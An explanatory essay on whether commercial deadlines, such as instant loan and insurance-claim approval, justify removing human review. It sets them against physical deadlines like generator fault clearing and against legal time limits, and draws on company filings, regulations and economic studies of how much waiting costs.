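# Commercial deadlines such as instant loan and claim approval as a reason to remove human judgment

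## Instant approval and the three sources of deadlines

With instant approval, software grants or refuses a loan, or pays an insurance claim, within seconds or minutes of the request, and no person looks at the case first. Lenders offer it for personal loans, small-business credit and credit at online checkouts. Insurers offer it mainly for small claims, where they can learn most of what they need from a photograph or an invoice. These firms advertise the speed as part of what they sell.

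Instant approval also serves as an argument for removing human judgment. Ten seconds is too short for a person to read a credit report, let alone ring an employer, so an applicant can get an answer that fast only if software decides alone. But someone chose the ten-second deadline, and the strength of the argument depends on who chose it and what would happen if the answer took an hour.

### An instant loan, step by step

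An applicant for an instant loan fills in a form on a phone, giving a name, an address, a date of birth, an amount and usually an income. A loan officer in a branch once filled in much of this form while talking to the applicant, and could ask why their income had dropped. Some lenders have also shortened the form. According to Fintech News Malaysia, the Malaysian bank Maybank asks for no income documents on its instant personal loan if the applicant's salary already goes into a Maybank account.

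The next step is checking the applicant's identity. Affirm's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report of a US company that lends to shoppers at the checkout, describes how the company does this. Affirm first establishes who the shopper is from basic information. A fraud model then weighs about 350 other data points, and the software either moves the application forward or asks the shopper for more information. Bank clerks used to check identity in person by looking at a passport. At this step, people are now involved only as fraud investigators, who may review transactions that Affirm's system flags.

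The software then typically fetches the applicant's credit file, a credit bureau's record of debts and missed payments, and converts it into a score. An underwriter, the employee who judges whether a borrower will repay, used to read that file and write a recommendation. For a new customer, Affirm's model expands the shopper's identifiers and purchase details into more than 1,000 data points. It estimates the probability of repayment month by month, then combines those probabilities with the loan length, purchase size, merchant and item to calculate a price and a risk score. Affirm reports that this takes seconds in "the vast majority of cases".

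The lender's rules turn a score into a decision. Maybank's personal loan requires a gross income of at least RM42,000 a year, and the bank lends no more than RM100,000 or four times the monthly salary, whichever is lower. Someone on the minimum income earns RM3,500 a month and can therefore borrow at most RM14,000. Nobody at the bank has to consider that limit on the day of the application, because people considered it when they wrote the rule. Affirm's software likewise applies the underwriting policies of the banks that issue many of its loans. Instant loans therefore still rely on human judgment to set policy, but they remove judgment about the individual applicant, including the loan officer's power to make an exception.

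If the loan is approved, the applicant sees the amount, rate, term and monthly repayment, and can accept or decline. The applicant is now the only person in the process with a chance to consider the decision. On a Maybank small-business loan, the money can arrive within one minute of acceptance, according to RinggitPlus' *Maybank Introduces SME Digital Financing Solution With 10-Minute Approval*. In a branch, an employee would commonly check the signed contract before releasing the funds.

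### An instant claim

A small insurance claim works similarly. A dog owner with a $300 vet's bill files a claim in the insurer's app and uploads the invoice. Software reads the invoice and checks it against the policy to determine whether the policy was in force on the day of treatment, whether it covers that treatment, and how much of the bill the owner must pay. If the owner pays the first $100 and the insurer covers 80% of the rest, the insurer pays $160. A fraud model then scores the claim based on signs such as a previously submitted invoice or a policy that is only a few days old. If the score is low, the software orders the payment.

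A claims handler used to do nearly all of this. The handler took the call, read the invoice, looked up the policy, rang the vet if something seemed odd and passed suspicious claims to an investigator. Much of that work was clerical, and a claimant loses little when software takes it over. But the handler also had to use judgment when the facts did not fit the wording of the policy. For example, if the vet's notes mention a limp two years ago, someone has to decide whether the torn ligament is a new injury or a pre-existing condition, which pet policies commonly exclude. An insurer can design its system to pay the easy claims instantly and still send that one to a person.

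Pet insurance suits instant approval because claims are frequent, and the savings are visible there too. Lemonade, a US insurer that builds its business on AI, reports in its *Shareholder Letter Q4 2025* that handling a pet claim cost $14 in 2025, down from $44 in 2021.

### Physical deadlines, commercial deadlines and legal time limits

A physical deadline is a time limit set by a natural process. Once it passes, no agreement can prevent the harm. Equipment on a power line has to cut off a short circuit within a fraction of a second, before the current does damage, and a missile defence crew works under the same kind of limit.

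A commercial deadline comes from a firm's promise, its customers' expectations or its rivals' speed. MYbank, a Chinese online bank without branches, is a pure example of the first. It calls its small-business lending the "310 model" because applying takes under three minutes, approval takes under one second and there is zero human interaction, according to India Infoline's *MYbank makes financing more accessible for 45 million SME clients*. MYbank presents the absence of a person as a feature alongside the speed, whereas the usual argument is that the speed makes it necessary.

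Upstart, a US online lending marketplace, cites customers' expectations in a 2026 press release that describes its process as the "digital-first experience customers demand". Customers may well demand it, but a press release isn't evidence of how many borrowers would leave if a loan decision took an hour.

Rivals' speed is the most obvious of the three sources. Maybank announced that its ten-minute small-business loan was "setting a new benchmark for turnaround time" in Malaysia. McKinsey's *The lending revolution* describes a large European bank that cut its decisions on loans to small and medium-sized firms from 20 days to under ten minutes and raised its win rate by a third. McKinsey, a consultancy, advises banks on such projects and does not name this one. Still, the bank had accepted 20-day decisions until it saw that it could gain business by being faster.

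Firms also relax the commercial deadlines they set. A Maybank applicant whose income records are held elsewhere uploads documents and gets an answer the same day. A business that is new to the bank waits a little longer while Maybank verifies it. Affirm's software pauses to request more data when its fraud model requires it. In each case the firm allows more time because it is missing information. Whether it should also do so when a case needs judgment remains an open question.

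A legal time limit is the longest time that a law allows for a decision. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant the outcome. This limit does not require a lender to answer in ten seconds.

One case can have several deadlines at once. A homeowner with a burst pipe may need money before the water ruins the floor. That physical deadline is some hours away, and the lender's commercial deadline of some seconds is much shorter. The physical deadline justifies a quick answer, but it doesn't justify requiring one within seconds.

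"Commercial" is a better word for deadlines such as instant loan approval than "manufactured", which critics often use, because it identifies only where the time limit comes from. "Manufactured" implies that the firm invented the hurry, perhaps to get rid of the reviewer, and that claim about motive needs its own evidence. The word also suggests that the hurry is unreal, but a time limit made up by a marketing department can still matter a good deal to somebody who needs the money tonight.

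### Human review and nominal review

The argument from speed concerns human review, which here means that a person with the authority, information and time to change the outcome looks at the individual case. An employee who sees only the score lacks the information, and one who must ask a manager before overruling the software may lack the authority.

Review is nominal when a person signs off decisions without the time or information to change them. Dividing working hours by the number of decisions often reveals this. An employee who has to clear 400 approvals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, with no breaks. The firm can truthfully state that a person approved every loan, but the applicant gets little that software alone would not have given. A firm trying to meet a commercial deadline can therefore remove human judgment either by taking the person out or by leaving them too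 little time to use it.

A middle course is referral, in which software decides the cases it can and sends the rest to a person. Affirm's fraud investigators, for example, work on referrals. A firm can then give most customers an instant decision while a minority wait for a person to review their cases.

### How common instant decisions are

Some firms already fully automate most of their loans. In the first half of 2026, 91% of the loans on Upstart's marketplace were fully automated, "with no human intervention by Upstart", according to Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator. The marketplace produced about 983,000 loans in those six months.

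Upstart's 91% figure does not show how often a person looks at a refusal, because it is the share of completed loans that were made without human involvement. It leaves out everyone who asked for a loan and did not get one. Only 19.2% of the genuine rate inquiries in that half-year became loans, and the rest include both people whom the software turned down and people who saw an offer and left.

The remaining 9% does not measure human review either. Upstart employs people for onboarding and verification, and an employee who checks that a payslip is genuine counts as human involvement despite having no say over the credit decision. For car loans and home-equity credit lines, Upstart counts human involvement only up to approval, because local requirements and outside parties in some places require human action before the loan is paid out. A loan can therefore count as fully automated even if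 a person handled it after approval.

Affirm gives no percentage beyond its "vast majority", but it handled $50.2 billion of purchases in the year to June 2026. Repeat customers made 96% of the transactions. That makes the speed less surprising, since Affirm already knows how most of these people repay.

Qorus' *MYbank leverages AI to serve 53 million SMEs* (2024) reports that MYbank had served more than 53 million small firms by the end of 2023. Its most excluded customers borrow an average of RMB 4,500, or about $635, according to The Asian Banker's *MYbank's Jiang Hao the adoption of AI in banking is irreversible*. Few banks could pay an underwriter to spend an afternoon on a loan that small.

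The evidence for insurance is thinner. Lemonade (2026) tells investors "We process claims instantly" and reports 3.52 million customers, but doesn't say what share of claims it processes instantly. It could be nearly all of them or only the small and simple ones.

These figures all come from companies that built their business on speed and have reason to present it favorably. Upstart's and Affirm's figures are more reliable than MYbank's, because both companies can face legal liability for misleading statements in their securities filings, while MYbank's one second is a slogan that the business press has repeated.

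The wider market is slower. PYMNTS's *The State of Digital Lending Readiness*, an October 2024 survey of banks and credit unions, found that 7% could fulfil consumer loans within minutes on average. For small-business loans, 2.4% could do so, and 74% took two days or more. The shares able to lend within minutes may have risen since.

Yet 70% of the same institutions had mostly automated their consumer lending, and most of those were not delivering loans in minutes. Payout may explain part of the gap, since fulfilling a loan involves more than deciding on it. But lenders evidently also have reasons to automate that do not depend on promising a decision in seconds, which is grounds for caution when a firm gives that promise as its whole explanation.

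The first step in testing that explanation is to establish what happens when a deadline passes, because this separates a limit nobody can move from one the firm can. The next step is to weigh how waiting hurts the applicant and the firm, what harm a pause can prevent, and how much a reviewer adds, which may be a lot or close to nothing. Only after that is it worth asking whether the firm is short of time or is saving on staff, whether faster rivals leave it any choice, and what the law accepts as a reason to decide without a human. The last step is to decide which cases software should settle alone, which should go to a person, and how anyone would find out that the split was wrong.

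## What happens when a deadline is missed

Whether a deadline leaves room for human judgment depends on what happens one minute after it passes, who could move it, and whether the case can wait safely. A case that can wait safely is in a holding state, like an aircraft circling above a busy airport. Holding states can run out, as the aircraft's does when its fuel gets low.

If little changes when a decision is a minute late, the next question is what changes when it is an hour late, and then a day late. The time available for human review ends when the delay has serious consequences, which may be long after the advertised deadline.

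### A short circuit near a generator

In a power station, steam or water turns a heavy rotor in step with the grid's alternating current. The rotor's speed normally holds steady because the turbine puts in as much power as the grid takes out. A short circuit on a nearby line can bring the voltage there almost to zero, and then almost no power can leave the generator, but the turbine keeps driving the rotor. *Analytical approximations of critical clearing time for parametric analysis* (Roberts, Champneys and colleagues, 2015) assumes that governors, which control the turbine's power, cannot react quickly enough to reduce it during the fault. The surplus power therefore speeds up the rotor and becomes kinetic energy, as *Efficient Synchronization Stability Metrics for Fault Clearing* (2014) explains, much as a car's wheels spin faster when they hit ice and the driver's foot stays on the accelerator.

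Engineers track the rotor angle, which measures how far the generator's rotor has run ahead of the grid. Relays detect the fault, and circuit breakers then disconnect the faulty line, which is called clearing the fault. Power can then leave the generator again. Because the rotor is ahead, the generator sends out more power than the turbine supplies, and the rotor slows down.

The rotor recovers if the grid can absorb the extra energy in time. Otherwise the rotor passes an angle beyond which it sends out less power than it receives, speeds up again and falls out of step with the grid. NPTEL's *Transient Stability*, a lecture from an Indian engineering course, calls this "loss of synchronism". The station's protection then has to disconnect the generator.

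The critical angle is the largest rotor angle at which clearing the fault still works, and the critical clearing time is how long the rotor takes to reach it. If the fault blocks all power transfer, the rotor accelerates at a constant rate of ωPm/2H. Anything that accelerates from rest at a constant rate *a* covers ½*a*t² in a time t, so the rotor angle grows by ωPmt²/4H. The fault becomes critical when that growth equals the gap between the starting angle and the critical angle. Solving for t gives:

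t = √(4H(δc − δ0) / (ωPm))

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| H | Inertia constant: the energy in the spinning rotor divided by the generator's rated power | 5 seconds |
| Pm | Power from the turbine, as a share of the generator's rating | 0.8 |
| δ0 | Rotor angle when the fault begins | 0.47 radians (27°) |
| δc | Critical angle | 1.47 radians (84°) |
| ω | Angular frequency of the grid | 377 radians per second (60 cycles per second) |

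With these values, the top of the fraction is 4 × 5 × 1.00 = 20 and the bottom is 377 × 0.8 = 301.6. The fraction is 0.0663, and its square root is about 0.26 seconds. A person takes roughly that long just to press a button after a light comes on.

Automatic equipment is fast enough. On a high-voltage line, a modern relay typically detects a nearby fault within one or two cycles of the current, and the breaker takes two or three more to interrupt the current. At 60 cycles a second, the total is 50 to 83 milliseconds. *A Time-to-Boundary Margin for Transient Stability* (Mešter, 2026) uses similar figures of 80 and 100 milliseconds as model inputs. The equipment therefore needs well under half of the 0.26 seconds, and the rest is a margin for backup protection if the first breaker sticks.

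A generator that misses the critical clearing time even slightly loses synchronism. In an NPTEL simulation of a generator much like the one above, the generator stays in step when the breaker clears the fault after 0.253 seconds and loses synchronism when the breaker takes 0.2531 seconds. A minute later, it is too late for any decision to help. Nobody can extend the limit once the fault has begun, and nobody can hold the generator steady while deciding what to do, because the rotor gains speed for as long as the fault lasts.

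People still exercise judgment, but beforehand, when engineers choose which readings should trip the breaker, much as a lender's staff write the rules for its software. But the relay's decision is far narrower, based on currents and voltages. If it disconnects a healthy line by mistake, the operators will notice and can usually reconnect it, whereas a lender may never find out that it refused someone who would have repaid. So the case for leaving short circuits to machines rests partly on the quarter-second deadline and partly on how easily people can notice and undo a mistake.

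### An incoming rocket

A missile defence crew has more time. The intercept window, the time left to decide whether to launch, is the rocket's distance divided by its speed, minus the interceptor's flight time.

Suppose a radar detects a rocket 24 km from the point where the crew plans to hit it, and the rocket travels at 600 metres a second. It will reach that point in 40 seconds. If the interceptor needs 12 seconds to get there, the crew has to launch within 28 seconds. If the system needs 8 of those seconds to track the rocket and predict where it will land, a person has 20 seconds left. In that time, a trained officer could check the track against known aircraft and stop a launch, but could hardly consult anyone.

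If the radar first detects the same rocket at 12 km, tracking and flight take up all 20 seconds before the meeting point, so only software can act in time. The crew could therefore let an officer decide on distant launches and leave only the close ones to software. A physical deadline can rule out human review in some cases without ruling it out in every case of the same kind.

The rocket lands within a minute of the intercept window closing. The crew cannot move the deadline during the attack, although a radar placed further forward would have given them more time. Holding fire is unsafe because the rocket keeps coming. Firing is also unsafe if the object turns out to be an airliner, so the 20 seconds are worth using.

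Missing a deadline doesn't always cause harm. Israel's Iron Dome system predicts where each rocket will fall, so its crews can ignore those heading for open ground, and no harm follows when the intercept window closes. These rockets travel as fast as the others, so whether a deadline is binding must depend on the harm from missing it as well as on speed.

### A loan or claim that is still pending

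A lender promises an applicant an answer in ten seconds, but a minute after the deadline the applicant's phone shows "pending". The applicant has no less money than before, and the lender still has its funds. The dog owner with the $300 vet's bill is in a similar position, since the insurer still owes $160 and the vet has already treated the dog.

The lender can still lose a sale if the applicant gives up. For one shopper at an online checkout, the loss can be sudden, since a shopper who is still waiting at 50 seconds may have left by 60. But shoppers run out of patience at different times, so across thousands of them the lender's losses grow gradually with the wait, at a rate it can measure. A shopper who leaves can also pay by card or come back the next day.

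The firm can move the deadline by changing its promise. Affirm's and Maybank's software already takes longer when it lacks information. Sometimes a lender has less freedom, for example because it has agreed response times with a shop. It would then have to renegotiate them, which is inconvenient but quite possible.

When a deadline is missed, an application can safely stay "pending", and American credit law has a formal version of this status. *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B, allows a lender that needs more information to send a notice of incompleteness. The notice must specify what is missing and give the applicant a reasonable time to supply it. If the applicant does so, the lender must decide the application.

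The official commentary on the same rules also describes applications in a "gray band", which a scoring system neither approves nor refuses. The lender then assesses the applicant's record by judgment. This referral fits within the ordinary time limit.

Leaving a decision pending can fail in two ways. The wait may never end, so the applicant can't plan and may turn down another offer in the meantime. Or the applicant may face a physical deadline that arrives before the decision. Legal time limits address the first problem and, as the rules on health claims show, partly address the second.

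### How long the law allows

Regulation B gives a US lender 30 days to answer a credit application, starting only once the lender has all the information it normally considers. A lender that spent two days on human review would still answer four weeks before the limit. When the applicant is a business with revenue above $1 million a year, the rule requires notice within a reasonable time rather than a set number of days.

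Deadlines for handling insurance claims vary by state. Under the Florida statute in the Florida Senate's *Insurer's duty to acknowledge communications regarding claims; investigation* (2025), home insurers must acknowledge a claim within seven days and carry out any inspection of the building within 30 days of receiving the policyholder's proof of loss. In Texas, the main deadline for claims by businesses runs from the day the insurer has everything it needs, according to the Texas Department of Insurance's *Consumer rights for commercial property insurance*. Counsel Stack's *Notice of Acceptance or Rejection of Claim* (2026) reproduces the Texas statute. For California, Property Insurance Coverage Law's *Know the Regs to Use the Regs*, a post on a law firm's blog, quotes a rule that requires insurers to accept or deny a claim "immediately" and sets an outer limit.

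Federal rules cover many health claims. *§ 2560.503-1 Claims procedure*, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), applies to employer health plans. A fact sheet from CMS (2024), the federal agency that runs Medicare, describes time limits that apply from January 2026 to prior authorization, an insurer's advance approval of treatment. These limits cover private Medicare plans and the public programs for children and people on low incomes, but not requests for drugs.

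| Decision | Legal time limit | Extra time allowed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit, US | 30 days from a complete application | The applicant's time to supply missing information | CFPB |
| Home insurance claim, Florida | 60 days from notice of the claim | Up to 30 days in an emergency | Florida Senate |
| Commercial property claim, Texas | 15 business days from receiving all information | 45 days if the insurer gives reasons | Texas Department of Insurance |
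| Insurance claim, California | 40 days from proof of the claim | Not compared here | Property Insurance Coverage Law |
| Urgent health claim, employer plan | 72 hours | Up to 48 hours to decide after missing information arrives | eCFR |
| Approval before treatment, employer plan | 15 days | 15 days | eCFR |
| Refusal of a claim after treatment, employer plan | 30 days | 15 days | eCFR |
| Prior authorization, Medicare Advantage and Medicaid | 72 hours if urgent, otherwise 7 days | Not compared here | CMS |

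Even the shortest of these limits, 72 hours, gives a person time to read the file. An insurer with too few reviewers might still struggle to meet it, but hiring more would solve that problem. Extra staff would not help with a short circuit, which has to be interrupted faster than any person can react.

Several of the rules also allow more time for harder cases. A Texas insurer that suspects arson has 30 days to decide instead of 15 business days, and any insurer that needs longer can have it if it explains why. A promise to answer everyone in ten seconds allows no extra time for harder cases, unless the firm exempts those it refers to a person.

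Interest, the usual penalty for late payment, also suits a loss that grows gradually. California's legislature passed a bill that would charge insurers 20% annual interest when they miss a deadline for paying a claim (Recamara, 2026, *California passes three bills tightening claims and nonrenewal rules for insurers*). The bill was awaiting the governor's signature in early September. On a $50,000 claim, the interest would be about $27 a day, or two cents for the first minute. Florida also charges interest, but its penalty jumps at the deadline because an insurer that pays on day 61 owes interest from the day it received notice of the claim.

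Legal time limits are a human choice, and states do change them. Insurance Journal's *Washington Updates Insurance Claims Handling Rules, Sets New Deadlines* (2026) reports that Washington State revised its rules, including insurers' deadlines for responding to policyholders.

The long limits show that legislators and regulators, who had seen policyholders' complaints about delay, still thought insurers needed days or weeks for some decisions. But waiting can do harm within those limits. A family can run out of money well before Florida's 60 days are up. The limits are maximums, and the rule for urgent health claims requires an answer "as soon as possible" within the 72 hours.

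### Lengthening a physical deadline

Engineers can sometimes lengthen physical deadlines too, so the contrast with commercial ones is less sharp than it looks. For a 500-megawatt generator, Mešter gives a critical clearing time of 154 milliseconds at 120% of rated load, 180 at rated load and 206 at 80%. Cutting the load from 120% to 80% therefore adds 52 milliseconds. A heavier rotor would also help, but the time grows only with the square root of the inertia, so doubling the time takes four times the inertia. Giving an operator one full second in the earlier example would take about 15 times the inertia.

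Operators do better by acting before a fault. On a standard model of the New England grid, Mešter finds that one fault has a critical clearing time of about 425 milliseconds under normal conditions. When the power from every generator rises by 43%, that time falls to 100 milliseconds, which is barely long enough for the protection to clear the fault. An operator who foresees this can reduce the flow of power in advance.

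A grid may collapse with little warning. The Spanish and Portuguese blackout of April 28, 2025 began with rising voltages rather than a short circuit, and by Mešter's account the grid went from a secure state to collapse in about 78 seconds. Caution also has drawbacks. Roberts and colleagues note that when operators are uncertain about protection, they may have to restrict power flows and use more expensive or dirtier sources of electricity.

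Nuclear engineers have given operators far more time to respond. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, at first about 6% of full power, and will eventually melt if nothing cools it. The grace period is how long a plant stays safe without any action by its operators. Several countries have long used 30 minutes as a minimum. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to stay safe for 72 hours with no operator action and no outside electricity. Water flows by gravity from a tank above the steel containment vessel onto the vessel's surface and carries the heat away as it evaporates.

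Designers went to the expense of building in a grace period partly because people make bad decisions in a hurry. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators misread the state of the reactor in the first minutes of the accident and cut back the emergency cooling water. A grace period gives operators time to work out what is wrong before they act.

A lender could reasonably reply that three days of thinking time is worth paying for when a reactor accident can cost billions, but not when a wrong decision on a $500 loan costs a few hundred dollars. That argument is about whether reviewing a decision is worth the cost, and a lender that makes it is no longer claiming that there is no time for review.

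### Applicants with physical deadlines of their own

Some applicants cannot wait safely, whatever the firm's deadline, and health rules address this most directly. The federal rule for employer plans treats a claim as urgent if the ordinary time limits could seriously endanger the patient's life, health or ability to recover fully, or if a physician who knows the case thinks waiting would leave the patient in severe pain that only the treatment could control. This definition is close to the test at the start of this section, since it depends on what the delay would do to the patient.

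Seventy-two hours is still too long for a patient with a stroke or a ruptured appendix. In such emergencies, the rule bars a plan from refusing a claim for lack of prior approval if the patient could not have obtained it, for example because they were unconscious and needed immediate care. The hospital treats the patient first and the plan considers the claim afterwards, so the rule doesn't require a faster decision.

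The rule similarly protects patients in the middle of a course of treatment. A plan that wants to cut short approved treatment must give the patient enough notice to appeal and get an answer before the treatment stops. Treatment continues while the appeal is decided. In both situations, the law meets a physical deadline by changing the order of events so that a person still has time to review the claim.

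Home insurance handles urgency less well. After a storm tears off part of a roof, the family needs somewhere to sleep that night, and mold can start growing in wet walls within a day or two. A decision after 60 days comes too late for both problems. Florida's insurance regulator can give insurers up to 30 more days in a declared emergency, and the Texas regulator can add 15 days to each deadline after a disaster. Insurers need the extra time because thousands of claims arrive at once, but the extensions come when many policyholders most urgently need a decision.

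The case for speed is strong here, because software could approve a hotel bill in minutes, while a claims handler might not open the file for a week. But the family doesn't need a final decision on the whole claim that night. Florida's statute provides for partial payments while the insurer is still evaluating the claim. An insurer could pay $2,000 at once for a hotel and a tarpaulin, then send a person to assess the $80,000 roof. If the software approves the first payment by mistake, the insurer loses at most $2,000.

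An applicant's physical deadline is also a much better argument for instant approval than for instant refusal. A fast approval gets the family into a hotel, while a fast refusal only lets them start looking for money elsewhere sooner. A firm that cites urgent need to justify automation could therefore let software approve applications on its own and still have a person review the refusals.

The completion date of a house sale is harder to classify. No natural process sets it, so it isn't a physical deadline, and the seller could agree to move it. But the seller may need the money for another purchase, and neither the buyer nor the buyer's lender can insist on a later date. If the loan comes late, the buyer may lose both the house and the deposit all at once, so the buyer has almost as little room for delay as with a physical deadline.

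The buyer's deadline is usually weeks away, and the lender can learn the date on the day of the application. A few hours of human review would rarely put the sale at risk, provided the file doesn't first sit in a queue for a month. The danger for the buyer is a slow lender, but a lender can avoid long delays without deciding in seconds.

The firm needs a way to tell which applicants are really in a hurry. It could ask on the form when and why the applicant needs the money, but some people would exaggerate, as some patients presumably would if they could mark their own claims urgent. According to the Department of Labor, an employer health plan must treat a request for approval as urgent if a physician who knows the patient's condition tells the plan it is. A mortgage lender could ask for the sale contract, and a home insurer could check the address against the path of the storm.

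## What waiting costs and what it prevents

When an application can safely stay "pending", a person has time to review it, but waiting has a cost, which is the loss to the applicant and the firm per hour of delay. Each party's loss needs a separate estimate because an hour that costs an applicant a day's pay may cost the lender nothing. If a shopper loses patience and leaves, the lender loses a sale, but the shopper may be no worse off.

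### Estimating the cost of an hour

How much an applicant loses by waiting depends on what the money is for. Suppose a courier needs $500 to repair a van and loses $120 of income for every day without it. If the loan arrives at 9 p.m. instead of 8 p.m., the courier loses nothing, because the garage is shut. If it arrives just after the garage has filled its last slot for the day, the courier loses $120. Averaging the loss to $5 an hour would hide how much the value of a fast answer depends on the time of day.

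The cost of waiting is steadier for a homeowner refinancing at a lower rate. On a $300,000 loan, a rate one percentage point lower saves about $3,000 a year, so each day of delay costs about $8.20 and each hour about 34 cents.

The cost of waiting also depends on what the applicant can do in the meantime. Someone with a credit card can often use it for a day at little or no cost. A poorer borrower may have only a moneylender or a relative. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Mobile Instant Credit* notes that informal loans can also be quick to get, but are less reliable than instant phone loans and generally carry high to very high interest. For the poorer borrower, the cost of waiting includes the extra interest on whatever they borrow instead.

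Making applicants wait costs a lender mostly in lost sales. Suppose 1,000 applicants have to wait an hour, and 20 who would have taken a loan give up. If a loan earns $40 on average, the wait costs $800, or 80 cents per applicant. The lender can measure this cost by delaying its answers to randomly chosen applicants and comparing them with the rest. It should count people who leave but come back the next day as customers it kept. It should also check how the remaining borrowers repay, since a wait that loses 20 sales may still save money overall if it prevents enough defaults.

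Waiting affects an insurer differently, because a claimant can't take an existing claim to a rival. The insurer even earns a little interest while it holds the money, though at 4% the dog owner's $160 would earn less than two cents a day. But it risks losing the customer at renewal. The research firm J.D. Power, which surveys US homeowners after claims, has repeatedly found that satisfaction falls as claims take longer. Those claims last for weeks, though, and the slowest are often the largest or most disputed, which would annoy people anyway. While the surveys are good evidence for cutting weeks off a claim, they give little support for paying it in three seconds rather than three hours.

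### What faster mortgage lenders achieved

Some of the best evidence for speed comes from American mortgages. In *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending*, Fuster, Plosser and colleagues (2018) used records of nearly all US mortgages from 2010 to 2016. They started applications with 135 large nonbank lenders and classed a lender as online if an applicant could reach pre-approval without speaking to a loan officer.

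The average mortgage took just over 50 days from application to closing. Online lenders were faster than traditional lenders by 7.5 to 9.4 days for home purchases and 9.3 to 14.6 days for refinancing, depending on the statistical controls used. When applications doubled nationally, online lenders took an extra 7.5 days and traditional lenders an extra 13.5. Borrowers seem to have noticed the difference, because online lenders became popular in places where mortgages had been slow before those lenders arrived.

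Fuster and colleagues tested whether faster lenders were less careful by looking at loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which go mainly to people with low credit scores and small deposits. Online lenders' loans were about 35% less likely to default within a year. On a two-year measure that adjusts for differences in credit scores, the gap was about 25%. Careful borrowers may prefer to apply online, so the technology may not explain the whole gap, but these figures are evidence against the idea that faster lenders checked applicants less carefully.

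The study is better evidence for automation than for removing people. Online lenders kept their human underwriters and moved them into central offices. They saved time by collecting bank statements and tax records electronically and using software to flag missing or inconsistent documents. Quicken Loans, the largest of them, could approve an application in as little as eight minutes, but its borrowers still had to wait for the closing. A lender that finishes nine days ahead of its rivals could add two hours of human review and keep almost all of that lead.

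Some borrowers also paid more for online mortgages, which may show how much they value the service. In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (2017), Buchak, Matvos and colleagues found that online lenders charged 14 to 16 basis points more than other nonbank lenders on mortgages that met the standards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy most such loans. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so the premium on a $300,000 loan is $420 to $480 in the first year. The premium was slightly larger for borrowers with the highest credit scores. On Federal Housing Administration loans, online lenders charged about three basis points less, perhaps because poorer borrowers can't afford to pay for convenience.

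Speed alone probably doesn't explain this premium. The homeowner who saves $8.20 a day by refinancing gains about $120 from finishing 14.6 days sooner, but pays around $450 extra in the first year. Borrowers may be paying to avoid paperwork and branch visits, and a lender can eliminate both while still having a person review the file. Buchak and colleagues also could not rule out that online lenders' software was better at identifying borrowers who would accept a higher price.

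### Credit at the checkout

Shops have a more direct interest in instant credit because a customer's impulse to buy may fade. The American Marketing Association's *Buy Now Pay Later Increases Customer Spending* (2025) summarizes research by Stijn Maesen and Dionysius Ang, who found that customers who adopted instalment payments bought about 9% more often and spent about 10% more.

In *The Economics of "Buy Now, Pay Later"* (2024), Berg, Burg and colleagues report a larger effect from an experiment at a German online furniture seller. The seller offered randomly chosen customers a "buy now, pay later" option, which let them delay the whole payment without interest. Offering it raised sales by 20%. Between 60% and 70% of the increase came from customers who would otherwise have bought nothing, and the seller's profits rose even after defaults.

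The experiment behind that 20% compared credit with no credit, not fast credit with slow, so it doesn't measure the value of an instant decision. Berg and colleagues explain the result mainly by price. In their example, a table costs the seller $92 and sells for $100, and a customer is willing to pay only $95. If that customer has a 5% chance of never paying, a free loan lowers the expected price to $95. The customer buys, and the seller makes $3 on average. The discount would be the same if the loan took an hour to approve. As this explanation predicts, customers with poor credit responded two to three times as strongly as those with good credit.

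The experiment gives a rough upper limit on what waiting could cost the seller. If every customer who had to wait behaved as though no credit were offered, sales would fall from 120 to 100, or by a sixth. The real loss would probably be smaller, since someone who expects to wait weeks for a sofa may not mind waiting an hour for a loan. The seller could also accept the order immediately and settle the credit before dispatching the sofa.

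Sales figures also leave out the customers who don't want the product. In *Understanding Consumer Demand for "Buy Now, Pay Later"*, Aidala, Koşar and colleagues (2025) asked US consumers to choose between hypothetical payment plans. They estimated that average willingness to pay for standard buy now, pay later was negative, meaning that people would, on average, want compensation for using it. A shop can still profit from offering it to the minority who are keen, but their choices are a poor guide to what customers in general want.

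### Whether customers want speed itself

People may dislike waiting mainly because they can't see what is happening. Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, built a mock travel website and had 266 people search it for the same flight. Some got results instantly. Others waited between 10 and 60 seconds, watching a progress bar either alone or with a running list of the airlines being searched. Everyone got the same results. People who saw the list rated the service 5.36 out of 7 on average, and those who saw only the bar rated it 4.96. Ratings generally fell as the wait grew longer, but the list raised them at every length.

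In a second experiment, 118 people used two rival sites, one instant and one slow, and chose between them:

| Wait on the slower site | Chose it when it showed its work | Chose it with only a progress bar |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 62% | 42% |
| 60 seconds | 63% | 23% |

Each of these four groups had only about 30 people if the researchers divided them evenly, so 62% is hard to distinguish from an even split. It is safer to conclude that showing the work removed most of the penalty for being slow than that people prefer to wait. A minute's wait for a flight search is also very different from an afternoon's wait for a loan.

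How people judge a delay also depends on who seems to be doing the work. In *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (2020), Efendić, Van de Calseyde and Evans found that people trusted a prediction from software less when it arrived slowly. When a human made the prediction, people tended to take slowness as a sign of care. An applicant who watches a spinning wheel for an hour may therefore think the lender's app is broken, but may think the lender is thorough if told that a loan officer is reading the file. This gives firms a reason to display that message even when no loan officer is involved.

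A large British survey asked about loans directly. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?*, published in 2025 with the Alan Turing Institute, surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024. It asked them to pick from lists of possible benefits and concerns about using AI to assess how likely someone is to repay a loan. Some items on the two lists are near opposites:

| Possible benefit | Chose it | Opposite concern | Chose it |
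|---|---|---|---|
| Faster and easier applications | 58% | Unreliable, causing delays | 23% |
| Less likely than bank staff to discriminate | 44% | More likely to discriminate | 16% |
| More accurate than bank staff | 30% | Less accurate | 25% |

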